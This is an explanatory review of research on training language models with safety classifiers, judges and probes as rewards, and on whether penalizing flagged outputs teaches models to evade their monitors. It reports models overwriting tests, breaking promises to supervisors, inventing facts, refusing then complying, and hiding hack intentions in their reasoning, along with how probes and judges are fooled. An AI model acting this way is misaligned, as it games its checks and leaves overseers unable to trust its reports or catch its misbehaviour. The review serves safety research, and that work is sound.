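$R_{\text{helpful}}$ comes from a reward model trained only on helpfulness. The researchers fit the weights $w_i$ so that, when the model should refuse, a polite refusal scores higher than a preachy one, and both score higher than compliance. They labeled only 518 answers by hand, to tune the grader's instructions. They used a helpful-only model as the grader because this kind of model proved more precise at recognizing forbidden content.

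People familiar with the policy then rated answers from three versions of a large model.

| Training | Answers without unsafe content | Acceptable requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% |
| Rule-based reward | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The rule-based reward improved the model's own answers. On 790 unsafe prompts from real users, Llama Guard 2, a classifier that played no part in training, rated 95.2% of the rule-trained model's answers safe, compared with 85.7% for the helpfulness-only model.

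If a model is rewarded only for a safety classifier's verdict, the easiest way to earn the reward is to refuse everything. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a small Qwen model that reached near-perfect safety this way. When the reward also penalized excessive refusals, the model avoided this problem, and its safety score from a different classifier still rose from about 60 to over 97.

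Other designs combine a safety verdict with a reward for answering. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) uses a moderation classifier's harm score on harmful prompts and a general reward model on harmless ones. In *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026), a safe response to a sensitive prompt gets a reward of 0.5, plus 1.0 if it complies with the request. A needless refusal therefore gets a third of the reward for a safe response that complies.

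### Scoring the answer instead of the decision to refuse

With GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI moved to a method it calls safe-completion training. *From hard refusals to safe-completions* presents it as a further step after the rule-based rewards OpenAI developed for GPT-4. OpenAI's earlier refusal training had taught models to decide from the prompt whether to comply fully or refuse, which made their answers depend too much on wording. The earlier model o3 gave full instructions for igniting fireworks material from a distance when the request read like a technical exercise, but refused to give the same details when the wording sounded more suspicious.

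Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, explain that the new reward depends on the final answer. One model scores its safety $s$ and another its helpfulness $h$, both from 0 to 1, and the reward is their product:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

Suppose detailed instructions for a dangerous task score $h = 1$ and $s = 0$, a general overview scores $h = 0.6$ and $s = 1$, and a bare refusal scores $h = 0.1$ and $s = 1$. Multiplying the scores gives rewards of 0, 0.6 and 0.1, so the model learns to give the overview. Adding them would give the detailed instructions 1.0, almost as much as the refusal's 1.1. Severe violations get the lowest safety scores, so the reward also discourages serious harm more than borderline content.

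However, multiplication makes the safety grader's mistakes more serious. If the grader wrongly gives the detailed instructions a 1, they earn a reward of 1, compared with 0.6 for the overview. A harmful answer that the grader fails to catch can therefore earn a higher reward than the best safe answer, because it does more of what the user asked.

Yuan and colleagues compared the two methods by giving two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini the same amount of safety training. On about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT, the safe-completion version was safer when the user's intent was unclear and about as safe otherwise. Its policy violations were also less severe. On malicious requests, its safe answers scored more than a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale, mostly because it offered warnings and alternatives instead of a bare refusal.

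The automatic graders in that test applied the same kind of content policies as the reward, so they could have made the same mistakes. Human reviewers who hadn't seen the policies gave similar results, at least on prompts about illicit behavior. They rated 90% of the new version's answers safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained version, and clearly unsafe answers fell by a third. They found the new version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

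### Training a model to suit its filter

OpenAI's methods are meant to improve the model's answers whether or not a filter checks them later. In *Don't Walk the Line*, Ball and Haupt (2026) instead train a model to work well with a particular filter.

Ball and Haupt start from a problem with rewarding a model simply for getting past the filter. Suppose the filter gives each answer a harm score $t$ and blocks it at 0.5 or above. An answer at 0.49 then gets the same reward as one at 0.01. If extra detail makes an answer more useful but also more suspicious, the best strategy is to add detail until the score is just below the threshold. A small classifier error is most damaging there, because it can block a harmless answer or let a harmful one through. The argument is plausible, but Ball and Haupt didn't train a model to minimize blocking, so they have no direct evidence that its outputs would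 gather at the threshold.

What they do prove is that the model and filter together do worst at the threshold. Let $U_0(t)$ be the average value of showing an answer with score $t$, and $U_1(t)$ the average value of blocking it. The theorem assumes that showing never becomes more valuable as the score rises, that blocking never becomes less valuable, and that the threshold $\tau$ is where the two are equal. The system takes the better option, so its value is

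$$U(t) = \max\{U_0(t), U_1(t)\}$$

Showing an answer below the threshold is worth at least as much as showing one at the threshold, and blocking an answer above the threshold is worth at least as much as blocking one at the threshold. So $U(t)$ has its minimum at $\tau$.

A clearly safe answer is still worth more than a clearly harmful one. Suppose showing a harmless answer is worth 1, showing a harmful one is worth −1, and blocking is worth 0. If $t$ is the true probability of harm, showing an answer is worth $1 - 2t$ on average. The system's value falls from 1 at $t = 0$ to 0 at $t = 0.5$, and stays at 0 for higher $t$ because the system blocks those answers. Raising $t$ from 0.5 to 0.99 therefore doesn't change the system's value.

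The reward that Ball and Haupt chose is more generous:

$$R = u + |t - 0.5|$$

Here $u$ is the score from a general reward model, and the second term rewards distance from the threshold in either direction. An answer at 0.98 therefore gets the same 0.48 from the second term as an answer at 0.02. The term is meant to make unsafe answers more clearly unsafe, so that the filter can catch them more easily.

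The boundary term can make a model's disposition worse. Suppose that for one prompt, 70% of the model's answers score 0.02, 10% score 0.45 and 20% score 0.98. Their boundary rewards are 0.48, 0.05 and 0.48, for an average of about 0.44. Multiplying probability by advantage, as before, gives a push of +0.030 for the clearly safe answers, −0.039 for the borderline ones and +0.009 for the clearly harmful ones. Training then reinforces the clearly harmful answers, though less than the clearly safe ones. A reward of $1 - t$ would instead have given the clearly harmful answers a push of −0.145. The utility term may correct for this if its reward model gives low scores to harmful answers.

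Ball and Haupt trained Gemma 2 9B and three sizes of Qwen2.5, with Llama Guard 2 as the filter. About half of the 7,880 training prompts were jailbreaks, and the rest were ordinary instructions and harmful questions. GPT-4.1 then rated the harmfulness of what a user would see from 0 to 3, and blocked answers counted as 0. The table compares the full reward with each of its parts.

| Model | Before training | Utility only | Utility and boundary | Boundary only |
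|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

The full reward lowered harmfulness in every model, and helpfulness improved or didn't change significantly. For Qwen2.5 7B, harmfulness fell from 0.19 to 0.04, while helpfulness went from 2.72 to 2.75 on a scale from 1 to 4. But the utility reward alone did just as well for this model, so the drop isn't evidence that the boundary term helped. That term made a clear difference only for Gemma. When trained with the boundary term alone, the smallest model refused nearly everything, which explains its very low harmfulness. Each result comes from a single training run, with answers of at most 96 tokens.

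All these ratings are for the model and filter together. Ball and Haupt didn't test the trained models without the filter, so we can't tell from their ratings whether a model got better or its harmful answers just became easier to block. On harmful prompts, for example, the full reward cut the 14B system's harmfulness from 0.33 to 0.07 and its helpfulness from 2.89 to 2.56. The model may have refused more often, or the filter may have blocked more of its answers.

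One variant did make the model itself worse. It rewarded low harm scores on safe prompts and high ones on unsafe prompts, again to help the filter. After this training, the filter blocked 305 of the 14B model's test answers, up from 33. The filter also missed some of the more explicit answers, so the system's harmfulness rose from 0.14 to 0.27. A developer who trains a model to make its failures obvious therefore depends on the filter to catch nearly all of them.

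### Harm that the classifier confidently passes

A classifier can also be wrong about answers it scores far from the threshold. Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, studied this problem with Jev, a commercial classifier that returns the probability $p$ that an answer helps cause harm. Before any training, they tested it on 267 answers that people had labeled harmful, and it gave 30 of them a $p$ of 0.07 or lower.

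They then trained Llama 3.1 8B with a reward of $1 - p$ on harmful prompts and rewarded it for not refusing other prompts. In some runs they changed one part of the design. They tested the trained models without a filter on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests with its own classifier. They also used another language model to compare the trained models' answers to ordinary instructions with those of the original Llama. Each cell gives the results of two training runs.

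| Reward | HarmBench requests that produced harm | Comparisons won against original Llama |
|---|---|---|
| None (original Llama) | 28.7% | – |
| Jev's probability | 4.0%, 15.3% | 22.7%, 34.1% |
| Jev's yes/no verdict | 16.3%, 16.7% | 27.5%, 33.9% |
| Jev's probability, with a helpfulness reward | 1.7%, 3.3% | 59.4%, 53.2% |
| WildGuard's probability | 4.0%, 6.3% | 40.3%, 45.2% |

The classifier improved the model's disposition, and the helpfulness reward prevented most of the decline in the quality of ordinary answers. WildGuard, an open classifier, worked about as well by this measure.

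Lee and colleagues also used another classifier, Qwen3Guard, to track harmful answers that Jev confidently passed. In their main run with Jev's probability in the reward, these fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of all answers to harmful prompts. They fell in all 11 runs that used this kind of reward, though in four the drop was small enough to be chance. Harmful answers that Jev could detect usually fell faster, so the confidently passed ones made up a growing share of the harmful answers that remained.

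Falling recall during training therefore doesn't by itself establish evasion. Suppose 10 of every 100 answers are harmful and the classifier catches 8. Training removes 7 of the caught answers and 1 of the missed ones, which leaves one of each. Recall has dropped from 80% to 50%, but the model now produces fewer harmful answers of both kinds, caught and missed.

Using the yes/no verdict as the reward gave a worse result. The reward was 1 for any answer with $p$ below 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and confidently passed harm rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in the two runs. The models still did better on HarmBench than the original Llama, so a developer who looked only at that benchmark would have missed the problem. One likely reason for the worse result is that the yes/no reward gave the algorithm less to learn from. In 92% of the groups of answers to harmful prompts, every answer received the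 same reward, so there was no training signal, compared with 70% to 75% when the reward was a probability.

This result gives some support to Ball and Haupt's warning about rewarding a model only for passing. But Jev classified the additional harmful answers as safe with high confidence, far from the threshold. The boundary term would give each of them at least 0.43 out of a possible 0.5.

In one run with WildGuard as the reward, some of the model's answers opened with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for. Harmful answers that WildGuard confidently passed rose from 0.95% to 2.01%, as judged by OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, and most of the increase came from these refuse-then-comply answers. Qwen3Guard rated most of these answers safe, so it detected no increase.

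The actual amount of missed harm is uncertain. Two people reviewed answers from two of the Jev runs and, in their final labels, marked as harmful only 13.3% of the confident passes that Qwen3Guard had flagged. They often disagreed about which ones were harmful. Stronger models didn't resolve the uncertainty. Of the ten confidently passed answers that the reviewers finally labeled harmful, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each caught only one.

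### Does the model learn the rule or the grader?

A model that refuses and then answers anyway has learned something about what its classifier accepts, without necessarily knowing that a classifier exists. More capable models sometimes reason openly about how they expect to be graded. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tests whether such beliefs change what a model does. It calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that the model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards.

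A reward-seeking model and one that follows its developers' wishes behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore gave models false beliefs that put the two in conflict. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and papers in which the grader prefers one style of code and OpenAI's leadership prefers another. A second copy learned the reverse. The documents described only what each party wanted, with no examples of a model acting on it. The measure is how much more often the first copy uses a style $f$ than the second:

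$$\text{gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

$R$ is the share of answers with style $f$, $G$ is the grader's preference, and $D$ is the developer's preference. A positive gap means that the model's answers match the grader's preference more closely than the developer's.

Each part of this design addresses a specific problem. If the researchers had stated the grader's preference in the prompt, the model might have recognized a test. In one such experiment, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. If the documents had described only the grader, the model might have assumed that users and developers wanted the same thing.

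As a check, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, one each to please the grader, the user and the leadership, and the method identified the right party in most tests. The exception was the model trained to please users, which slightly favored the grader in three of four tests. The researchers think this model hadn't learned its preference well.

They then applied the method to four checkpoints (saved copies) of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. The gap in favor of the grader grew over the run. Gaps between other pairs, such as users and leadership, changed little, so training had specifically made the model more sensitive to its grader.

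A further test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a tool it needed to finish the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing and leadership wants honesty | Believes the grader rewards honesty and leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Reversing the beliefs changed the early checkpoint's behavior by 16 percentage points and the late one's by 78. In one case, the late checkpoint recalled that leadership counted any broken promise as a failure, reasoned that honesty would fail the unit tests, and broke the promise. The same pattern appeared in a task where the model could falsify a report.

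Training on reward hacks had a similar effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained two models on coding tasks, and they learned to cheat by editing the tests. In the coding-style test, the average gap in favor of the grader rose from 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 for the cheating version. For Kimi K2.5, which Redwood thought had learned cheating less thoroughly, the gap rose only from 2 to 15. Højmark and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that training on overt reward hacks can cause emergent misalignment.

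It's uncertain how far these findings apply to safety classifiers. The o3 checkpoints came from one training run, which aimed at capabilities and didn't use a safety classifier's verdicts. Most of the tests were short programming tasks. The fine-tuning may also have changed more than the intended beliefs, although that is less likely to explain why the late checkpoint reacted so much more strongly than the early one.

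If a safety classifier did produce reward-seeking, the classifier's reward might not remove that behavior. A model that refuses a dangerous request because it expects a grader to check gets the same reward as one that refuses because the request is dangerous. Penalizing further bad behavior could then mainly teach the model what the grader checks. An earlier attempt to train a model not to scheme, which Højmark and colleagues cite, provides some preliminary support for this. The training carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders.

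## Does penalizing flagged outputs teach a model to evade the monitor?

Penalizing flagged outputs often teaches a model to evade the monitor, at least when the model is small and the flagged behavior earns high reward from another source, but it can also stop the flagged behavior. The outcome depends on what kinds of mistakes the monitor makes, how heavy the penalty is, and how often the model can succeed without the flagged behavior.

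Wong and colleagues ran the most direct test. Their model, Qwen3-4B, wrote no chain of thought, so the monitors could use only its answers and activations. This excluded the separate problem of models hiding their intentions in their reasoning.

### Three tasks with a flaw in the reward

In the coding task, the model earned a reward of 0.5 for code that compiled and another 3 for passing the tests, which it could overwrite. In the medical task, each patient's question ended with a suggested diagnosis, which was wrong half the time. The model earned 1 for matching a physician's answer and 0.5 for a wrong answer that agreed with the patient. In the third task, the model wrote short biographies and earned reward for the number of factual claims, the share of them that were true, and the quality of the writing. The number of claims counted double, which gave the model an incentive to invent facts.

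Nobody prompted the model to exploit these flaws or fine-tuned it on examples of doing so. Wong and colleagues ran each condition ten times, shuffling the training data differently each time, because hacking occurred in only some runs.

The experiments used two kinds of monitor, probes and a judge. The probes were trained on other datasets, such as examples of deception in the case of the coding task. The judge was Qwen3 235B, a much larger language model, whose instructions described reward hacking in general but didn't mention the specific loophole.

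In the plain version of the coding experiment, the model lost 3 points of reward whenever the monitor flagged its answer. Most runs still ended in reward hacking, meaning that hacks outnumbered correct answers or that correct answers fell below half their original rate. Models trained under the judge solved slightly more problems than the untrained model, and those trained under the probe solved slightly fewer, while models trained without the loophole solved far more.

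### Two ways past a probe

A model can get a hack past a probe by exploiting mistakes the probe already makes, which Wong and colleagues call semantic evasion. It can also change its activations so that the same text gets a lower score, which they call representation evasion.

To tell the two apart, they ran the trained model's answers through the original model and compared the probe's scores. Suppose a hack scores 0.3 on the trained model's activations. If it also scores 0.3 on the original model's, the probe would have missed that text from the start. If it scores 0.8 on the original model's, training has changed how the model represents the text. The trained model's score minus the original's, here −0.5, is the representation drift.

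In every run with a probe penalty, semantic evasion came first, and the activations drifted only after hacking had become the dominant behavior. This may be because the penalty can favor low-scoring hacks over high-scoring ones only when a batch contains several hacks to compare. A developer who examined only the final model might wrongly conclude that it had learned to hack by disguising its activations.

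The drift was concentrated around layer 22 of 36, the layer the probe read. Layer 18 drifted somewhat, layer 9 did not drift, and layers 27 and 35 shifted slightly in the opposite direction. Probes at distant layers might therefore still work after the layer 22 probe has failed, though they could miss the same texts if they were trained on the same data.

A more specialized probe helped, but it prevented drift only in repeats of the runs it was trained on. Wong and colleagues trained the probe on hacks from three unmonitored coding runs, then repeated those runs with the probe as a penalty. None of the repeats ended in hacking, and the activations didn't drift. In seven runs with other data orders, the probe still suppressed hacking, but the activations drifted by −0.32 on average, about as much as with the ordinary probe. Preventing drift this way would therefore mean doing every large training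 run twice, which would usually cost too much.

Drift can also occur without any hacking. In one run with a sensitive probe, the model never hacked, but at first the probe falsely flagged about 60% of its answers. Over 400 steps, the model learned to avoid these false alarms as its activations drifted by about −0.2, and the flags almost disappeared. The training also made the probe less effective, so that it caught only 48% of a stored set of hacks after the run, down from 89% before. This loss was not visible in the model's outputs, and the probe would have missed many hacks if the model had begun hacking later.

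### Evasion that works on other judges

Hacks that fooled the judge were more likely to include explanations or other material that made them look like honest work. Several of these features became more common in monitored runs than in unmonitored ones, even though the judge was instructed not to rely on an answer's description of itself. Each feature was only weakly correlated with the judge's mistakes, so no single feature explains them.

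What the model learned also lowered the accuracy of judges that weren't used in training. In the three runs that Wong and colleagues checked, accuracy dropped by 43% for the training judge, 34% for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 33% for Kimi K2.5 and 30% for GLM 5.1. The paper doesn't state whether these are percentage points or relative changes, and with only three runs the margins of error are wide, about 15 to 20 in either direction.

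Some of the drop in accuracy may not be due to evasion. Before training, the Qwen judge caught 67% of hacks and wrongly flagged 3.5% of other answers, for an accuracy of 86%. If every answer became a hack of the same kind as before, its accuracy would fall to 67%. The same is true of GLM 5.1. But Kimi K2.5 caught 87% of hacks before training and DeepSeek V4 Flash caught 84%, so a change in the mix of answers would have lowered their accuracy by only a few points.

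Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) give a larger example in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They trained small judges to copy the quality scores of gpt-oss-120b, then used those judges to reward other models. Models trained by judges that reasoned before scoring also got very high scores from gpt-oss-120b, but they did so with outputs that deceived it. This is unsurprising, since the small judges had learned from gpt-oss-120b. But one of these models, built on Llama 3.1 8B, also beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative writing comparisons judged by GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training.

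A second judge is therefore a weaker check than it seems. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, cites a finding that nine leading judges made such similar mistakes that together they were only about as useful as two independent judges. Wong and colleagues suggest that stronger judges or better instructions might reduce the transfer.

### Why random mistakes do less harm

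The artificial monitors described earlier, which flip some of the true labels at random, did at least as well at 90% and 70% accuracy as real monitors that had seemed equally or more accurate before training.

Accuracy isn't the best basis for this comparison, because it depends on how common hacks are. A penalty discourages hacking only to the extent that it falls on hacks more often than on other answers. If the penalty is $\lambda$, the monitor's recall is $r$ and its false positive rate is $f$, the average difference is

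$$\lambda r - \lambda f = \lambda (r - f)$$

*Rate or Fate?* (2026), a study of noisy rewards, uses the same quantity, $J = r - f$, for automatic checkers that grade answers as correct or incorrect. $J$ is 0 for a checker that guesses at random and 1 for a perfect one. The table applies the formula to the coding monitors. For the real monitors, it uses rates measured before training.

| Monitor | Recall | False positive rate | $J$ |
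|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 0.80 |
| Artificial, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 0.40 |
| Qwen3 235B judge | 67% | 3.5% | 0.64 |
| Probe | 51% | 9.6% | 0.41 |

By this measure, the judge should have clearly beaten the 70% monitor and the probe should have tied with it, but the table describes the monitors before training. The artificial monitor's $J$ stays at 0.40 during training because whether a label gets flipped doesn't depend on the answer. The real monitors miss some kinds of hacks more than others, so their recall falls as the model shifts toward those hacks.

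Random errors still weaken a penalty, and we can work out when hacking pays despite it. Suppose the artificial monitor has accuracy $a$ and the penalty is 3, the same as the reward for passing the tests. A successful hack then earns

$$0.5 + 3 - 3a$$

on average. If the model solves the problem honestly with probability $s$, an honest attempt earns

$$0.5 + 3s - 3(1-a)$$

Hacking has a higher expected reward than an honest attempt when $s$ is below $2(1-a)$. The model solved about 35% of problems around the time hacking usually broke out. At 90% monitor accuracy, the threshold is 20%, so an honest attempt had an expected reward of 1.25, compared with 0.80 for a hack. At 70% accuracy, the threshold rises to 60%, and the expected reward is 0.65 for an honest attempt and 1.40 for a hack. This fits the finding that more accurate artificial monitors prevented more hacking.

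These averages combine problems of different difficulty, but the algorithm compares answers to the same problem. On a problem too hard for the model to solve, $s$ is 0, and hacking earns more reward on average than an honest attempt whenever the monitor's accuracy is below 100%.

Easier problems should therefore reduce hacking, and they did. On the standard problems, which the model initially solved 20% of the time, all ten unmonitored runs ended in hacking. On an easier set with a 49% success rate, only six did, and hacking began about 70 steps later on average. Even without a monitor, honest successes raise the average reward that a hack is compared with. At success rate $s$, the first hack on a problem earns $3(1-s)$ more than an average honest attempt, which is 2.4 at 20% and about 1.5 at 49%. Doubling the length of the runs on the easier problems made little difference, so the easier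 set didn't merely postpone the hacking.

### A checker with fewer mistakes can do more damage

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained two models on decimal sums with a deliberately corrupted checker to isolate the effect of patterned errors. Random errors slowed learning but had little effect on final performance. Rejecting correct answers in a particular format also only delayed learning, because the model switched to another format.

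Accepting wrong answers was more harmful. In one version, the checker accepted anything that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% for a perfect checker. When it was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. Besides inserting the word, the model began writing imitation Python programs with made-up results, because the word had appeared with that style of answer in its earlier training.

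To predict which words would be harmful, Egashira and colleagues averaged the true advantage of the answers that contained each one:

$$C(t) = \mathbb{E}\left[A^*(y) \mid t \text{ occurs in } y\right]$$

Here $y$ is an answer, $t$ is the word or other pattern, and $A^*$ is the advantage the answer would have under a perfect checker. Common patterns with a negative $C$ caused collapse, while those with a positive $C$ usually only stalled progress. Rare patterns with a negative $C$ tended to disappear before doing damage.

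Another test by Egashira and colleagues shows that a checker with a lower initial error rate can produce a worse model. A checker that accepted any answer within a margin above or below the correct one caused a plateau. When they changed it to accept near misses on only one side, it made fewer mistakes at the start, but the models ended up less accurate, possibly because the reward pushed them to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

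An occasional reliable check can limit the harm. Using the perfect checker once every ten steps mostly rescued the runs that would have stalled, but preventing collapse required using it every second step. The models usually still learned to trigger the faulty checker, but in answers that were also correct.

Random errors aren't always harmless either. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B still scored 72.0% on a mathematics test with rewards reversed on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without errors. But in the same experiment, Llama 3.1 8B collapsed with rewards reversed on only 30%.

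### What accuracy before training can predict

The four judges that Wong and colleagues compared had similar accuracy before training, from 85% to 92%. Qwen3 235B and GLM 5.1 were less than a percentage point apart, but models trained with GLM 5.1 as the judge solved 19.4% of test problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained with Qwen3 235B. More capable judges generally lost less accuracy during training. Letting a judge reason before its verdict helped Qwen3 235B but made GLM 5.1 worse. Liu and colleagues also found that small differences between judges on a fixed test did little to predict how useful they were in training.

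Some evidence points the other way. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small Qwen models on school mathematics with judges that saw each solution but not the correct answer. A judge with 3 billion parameters accepted a growing share of the smaller model's answers, from 57% to 91%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%.

Before training, Wang measured each judge's AUC, the probability that it scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. Judges with a higher AUC were later fooled less, with a correlation of −0.69 across 12 judge-model pairs. Within a family of judges, the larger ones were also fooled less.

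These results are compatible because Wang's judges varied more, with AUCs from 0.68 to 0.89, than the judges in the coding task, whose AUCs ranged from 0.82 to 0.91. A test before training can reject a poor judge, but it may not be able to rank several decent ones. It can also fail to distinguish between weaker judges. Two of Wang's had AUCs of about 0.70 on the same model, but by the end of training one accepted 98% of the wrong answers it would initially have rejected, and the other accepted 80%.

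### How strongly should the monitor affect the reward?

Wong and colleagues compared screening with two kinds of penalty. A progressive penalty grows with the monitor's score, so even slightly suspicious answers lose some reward. A thresholded penalty subtracts a fixed amount of reward once the score passes a threshold. A progressive penalty gives the model the most information about the monitor, and screening gives it the least.

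They also varied the size of the penalty and the sensitivity of the monitor. To compare all these settings, they calculated the monitor reward dominance, which is the average size of the penalty relative to the rest of the reward during the first 20 steps:

$$\text{avg}_{\,t \le 20}\left(\frac{|r_{\text{monitor}}|}{|r_{\text{format}}| + |r_{\text{correct}}|}\right)$$

If the model solves 20% of problems, its average reward is 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1. A monitor that flags 10% of answers, with a penalty of 3 for each, lowers that average by 0.3, so dominance is about 0.27. The model almost never hacks in the first 20 steps, so nearly all these flags are false positives. Dominance therefore mostly measures how often and how heavily the monitor penalizes answers that aren't hacks.

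Settings with higher dominance had fewer runs that ended in hacking (r = −0.65). In the probe runs, they also had more representation drift (r = −0.24). This correlation is negative because drift that hides hacks is a negative number, and it accounts for only about 6% of the variation in drift. A developer who strengthens the monitor's influence is likely to see less hacking, with some added risk of damaging the probe.

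Light penalties failed because a caught hack still earned at least as much as an honest failure, which earns 0.5. With a penalty of 1.5, a caught hack earns 2, so the model has no need to evade the monitor. With a penalty of 3 it earns 0.5, and with a penalty of 6 it earns −2.5. An insensitive monitor has a similar effect. The probe caught only 13% of stored hacks at the strictest of the three thresholds tested. At the loosest it caught 88%, but it also flagged about 40% of the other answers.

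In the heaviest setting, a progressive penalty of up to 6, four of the ten runs collapsed in another way. The model stopped trying to solve the problems and wrote useless answers that the probe didn't flag, such as a function that returned its input. When the probe flags most answers to a hard problem, an unflagged useless answer can earn the highest reward in its group. Wong and colleagues count this as hacking the monitor. The activations in such runs drifted by −0.62 on average, far more than in ordinary runs.

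*hacktrace* (2026) found a heavy penalty more useful. In its coding experiments, a model trained with a penalty weight of 1 still cheated in 30% to 39% of attempts after 120 steps. With a weight of 10 and a better-trained detector, cheating fell to 1.5% of attempts, and 30.8% passed honestly. A heavy penalty may be safe only if the detector rarely flags honest work, since each false alarm then lowers the model's reward by far more than a correct answer raises it.

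### Why screening didn't stop the hacking

Screening with a probe didn't shift the models' activations, but the models still learned hacks that the probe missed (semantic evasion). Screening with a judge was no better than a penalty.

Even when Wong and colleagues used perfect labels to screen out every true hack, four of the ten runs still ended in hacking. This happened because an answer counted as a hack only if it overwrote the tests and also failed to solve the problem. Answers that overwrote the tests but solved the problem stayed in the batch and earned full reward, so the model learned to overwrite tests. Once it did that routinely, its incorrect solutions became hacks whenever it had rigged the tests to pass. Screening removed those answers but, as in the earlier three-answer example, did not make them less likely.

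A penalty would have reduced the hacks directly. With screening, a developer also has to catch related behavior, which is one reason Wong and colleagues recommend combining screening with a sensitive monitor. Whether to penalize or screen depends on the monitor. Screening protects the activations that a probe reads. That protection doesn't help a judge, which reads only text, but a penalty at least discourages the hacks the judge catches.

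### Better designs and their limits

Wong and colleagues applied these lessons to the other two tasks. They made the monitors more sensitive and replaced some of the hardest training examples with easier ones. They also used the probes for screening instead of penalties and switched to a more capable judge.

In medical chat, the plain probe penalty had not helped. The improved version cut the rate of agreeing with wrong diagnoses by 22.4 percentage points compared with no monitor, and the improved judge cut it by 23.2. Both brought the rate down to that of a model trained without the flaw. Medical accuracy fell by 1.2 points with the probe and did not fall with the judge. To catch 75% of the hacks in a validation set, the probe had to flag 48% of the other answers, but dropping so many answers did little harm.

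On biographies, the improved judge eliminated hacking, a drop of 86.2 points, while the improved probe reduced it by only 9 points. The probe had caught 68% of hacks in the validation data but only about 30% of those that appeared as hacking emerged. In the table, detail is the number of claims relative to a maximum of 15.

| Training | Detail | Share of claims that were true |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 23% |
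| Reward without the flaw | 0.37 | 49% |
| Flawed reward, no monitor | 0.96 | 11% |
| Flawed reward, plain judge penalty | 0.93 | 9% |
| Flawed reward, improved judge | 0.40 | 32% |
| Flawed reward, improved probe | 0.88 | 11% |

The improved judge stopped the model from padding biographies with made-up details, but the model was still much less truthful than with a sound reward, so fixing the reward worked better than monitoring for its consequences. Some of the improvements also didn't transfer to the biography probe, where easier examples and screening made hacking slightly worse.

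In an earlier abstract, Wong and colleagues wrote that their designs reduced hacking from 70–100% to 0%. In the November 2026 version, they claim only that some of the designs returned hacking to its level before training. They also report that no method fully removed hacking without some loss of performance, although the improved judge in medical chat came very close.

All these runs used one small model. A larger one might find subtler ways around a monitor, and it may also be harder to build a good probe for. The researchers knew each loophole in advance and could label every answer, so they could measure recall throughout training and choose thresholds with some knowledge of the hacks. A developer who doesn't know the loophole won't have those labels. Representation drift is easier to track because doing so takes only the probe and a copy of the original model, but it gives no information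 about hacks that the probe would have missed from the start.

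## Does training on outputs change the reasoning that the filter never sees?

Training on outputs can change a model's chain of thought even if no filter or grader reads it. In small experiments, researchers penalized a model only for mentioning a behavior in its output. The model also stopped mentioning the behavior in its chain of thought, but continued to do it. Nobody has measured how strong this effect is in commercial models.

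Developers care about this question because the chain of thought can reveal a model's plan before it acts. A hack may look like ordinary code in the output but be spelled out in the reasoning. Some developers therefore keep the reasoning out of the reward so they can still use it as evidence. That precaution is enough only if rewarding the output does not also change the reasoning.

### When the reward depends on the reasoning

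The best-known evidence that training can make a chain of thought less useful for monitoring comes from penalizing the reasoning directly. In March 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI published *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. The reasoning model they were training to write code that passed tests found two hacks that worked on many tasks. One ended the program before the tests ran, with an exit code that signaled success, and the other made the testing software skip the tests.

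The monitor was GPT-4o, which is weaker than the model it monitored. It caught 60% of these hacks from the model's actions alone and 95% when it could also read the chain of thought, because the model often wrote down what it was about to do.

They then lowered the reward whenever the monitor flagged the reasoning. A little of this pressure made the model more capable and better behaved. Under more pressure, the model kept hacking at a substantial rate but stopped stating its intentions in its reasoning. The monitor that read the reasoning then caught almost none of the hacks, fewer than a monitor that saw only the actions, apparently because the innocent-looking reasoning made it less likely to flag the code.

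OpenAI ran those experiments on its internal systems. *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* (2026) reproduces the result on open models in two environments: short Python exercises that the model could solve honestly, and a grid puzzle where only hacking earned a reward. In both, the model learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while it kept hacking. Probes applied while the model reasoned still detected most hacks. But the reward didn't depend on those probes, and Wong and colleagues found that a probe becomes less accurate when its output is used to penalize the model.

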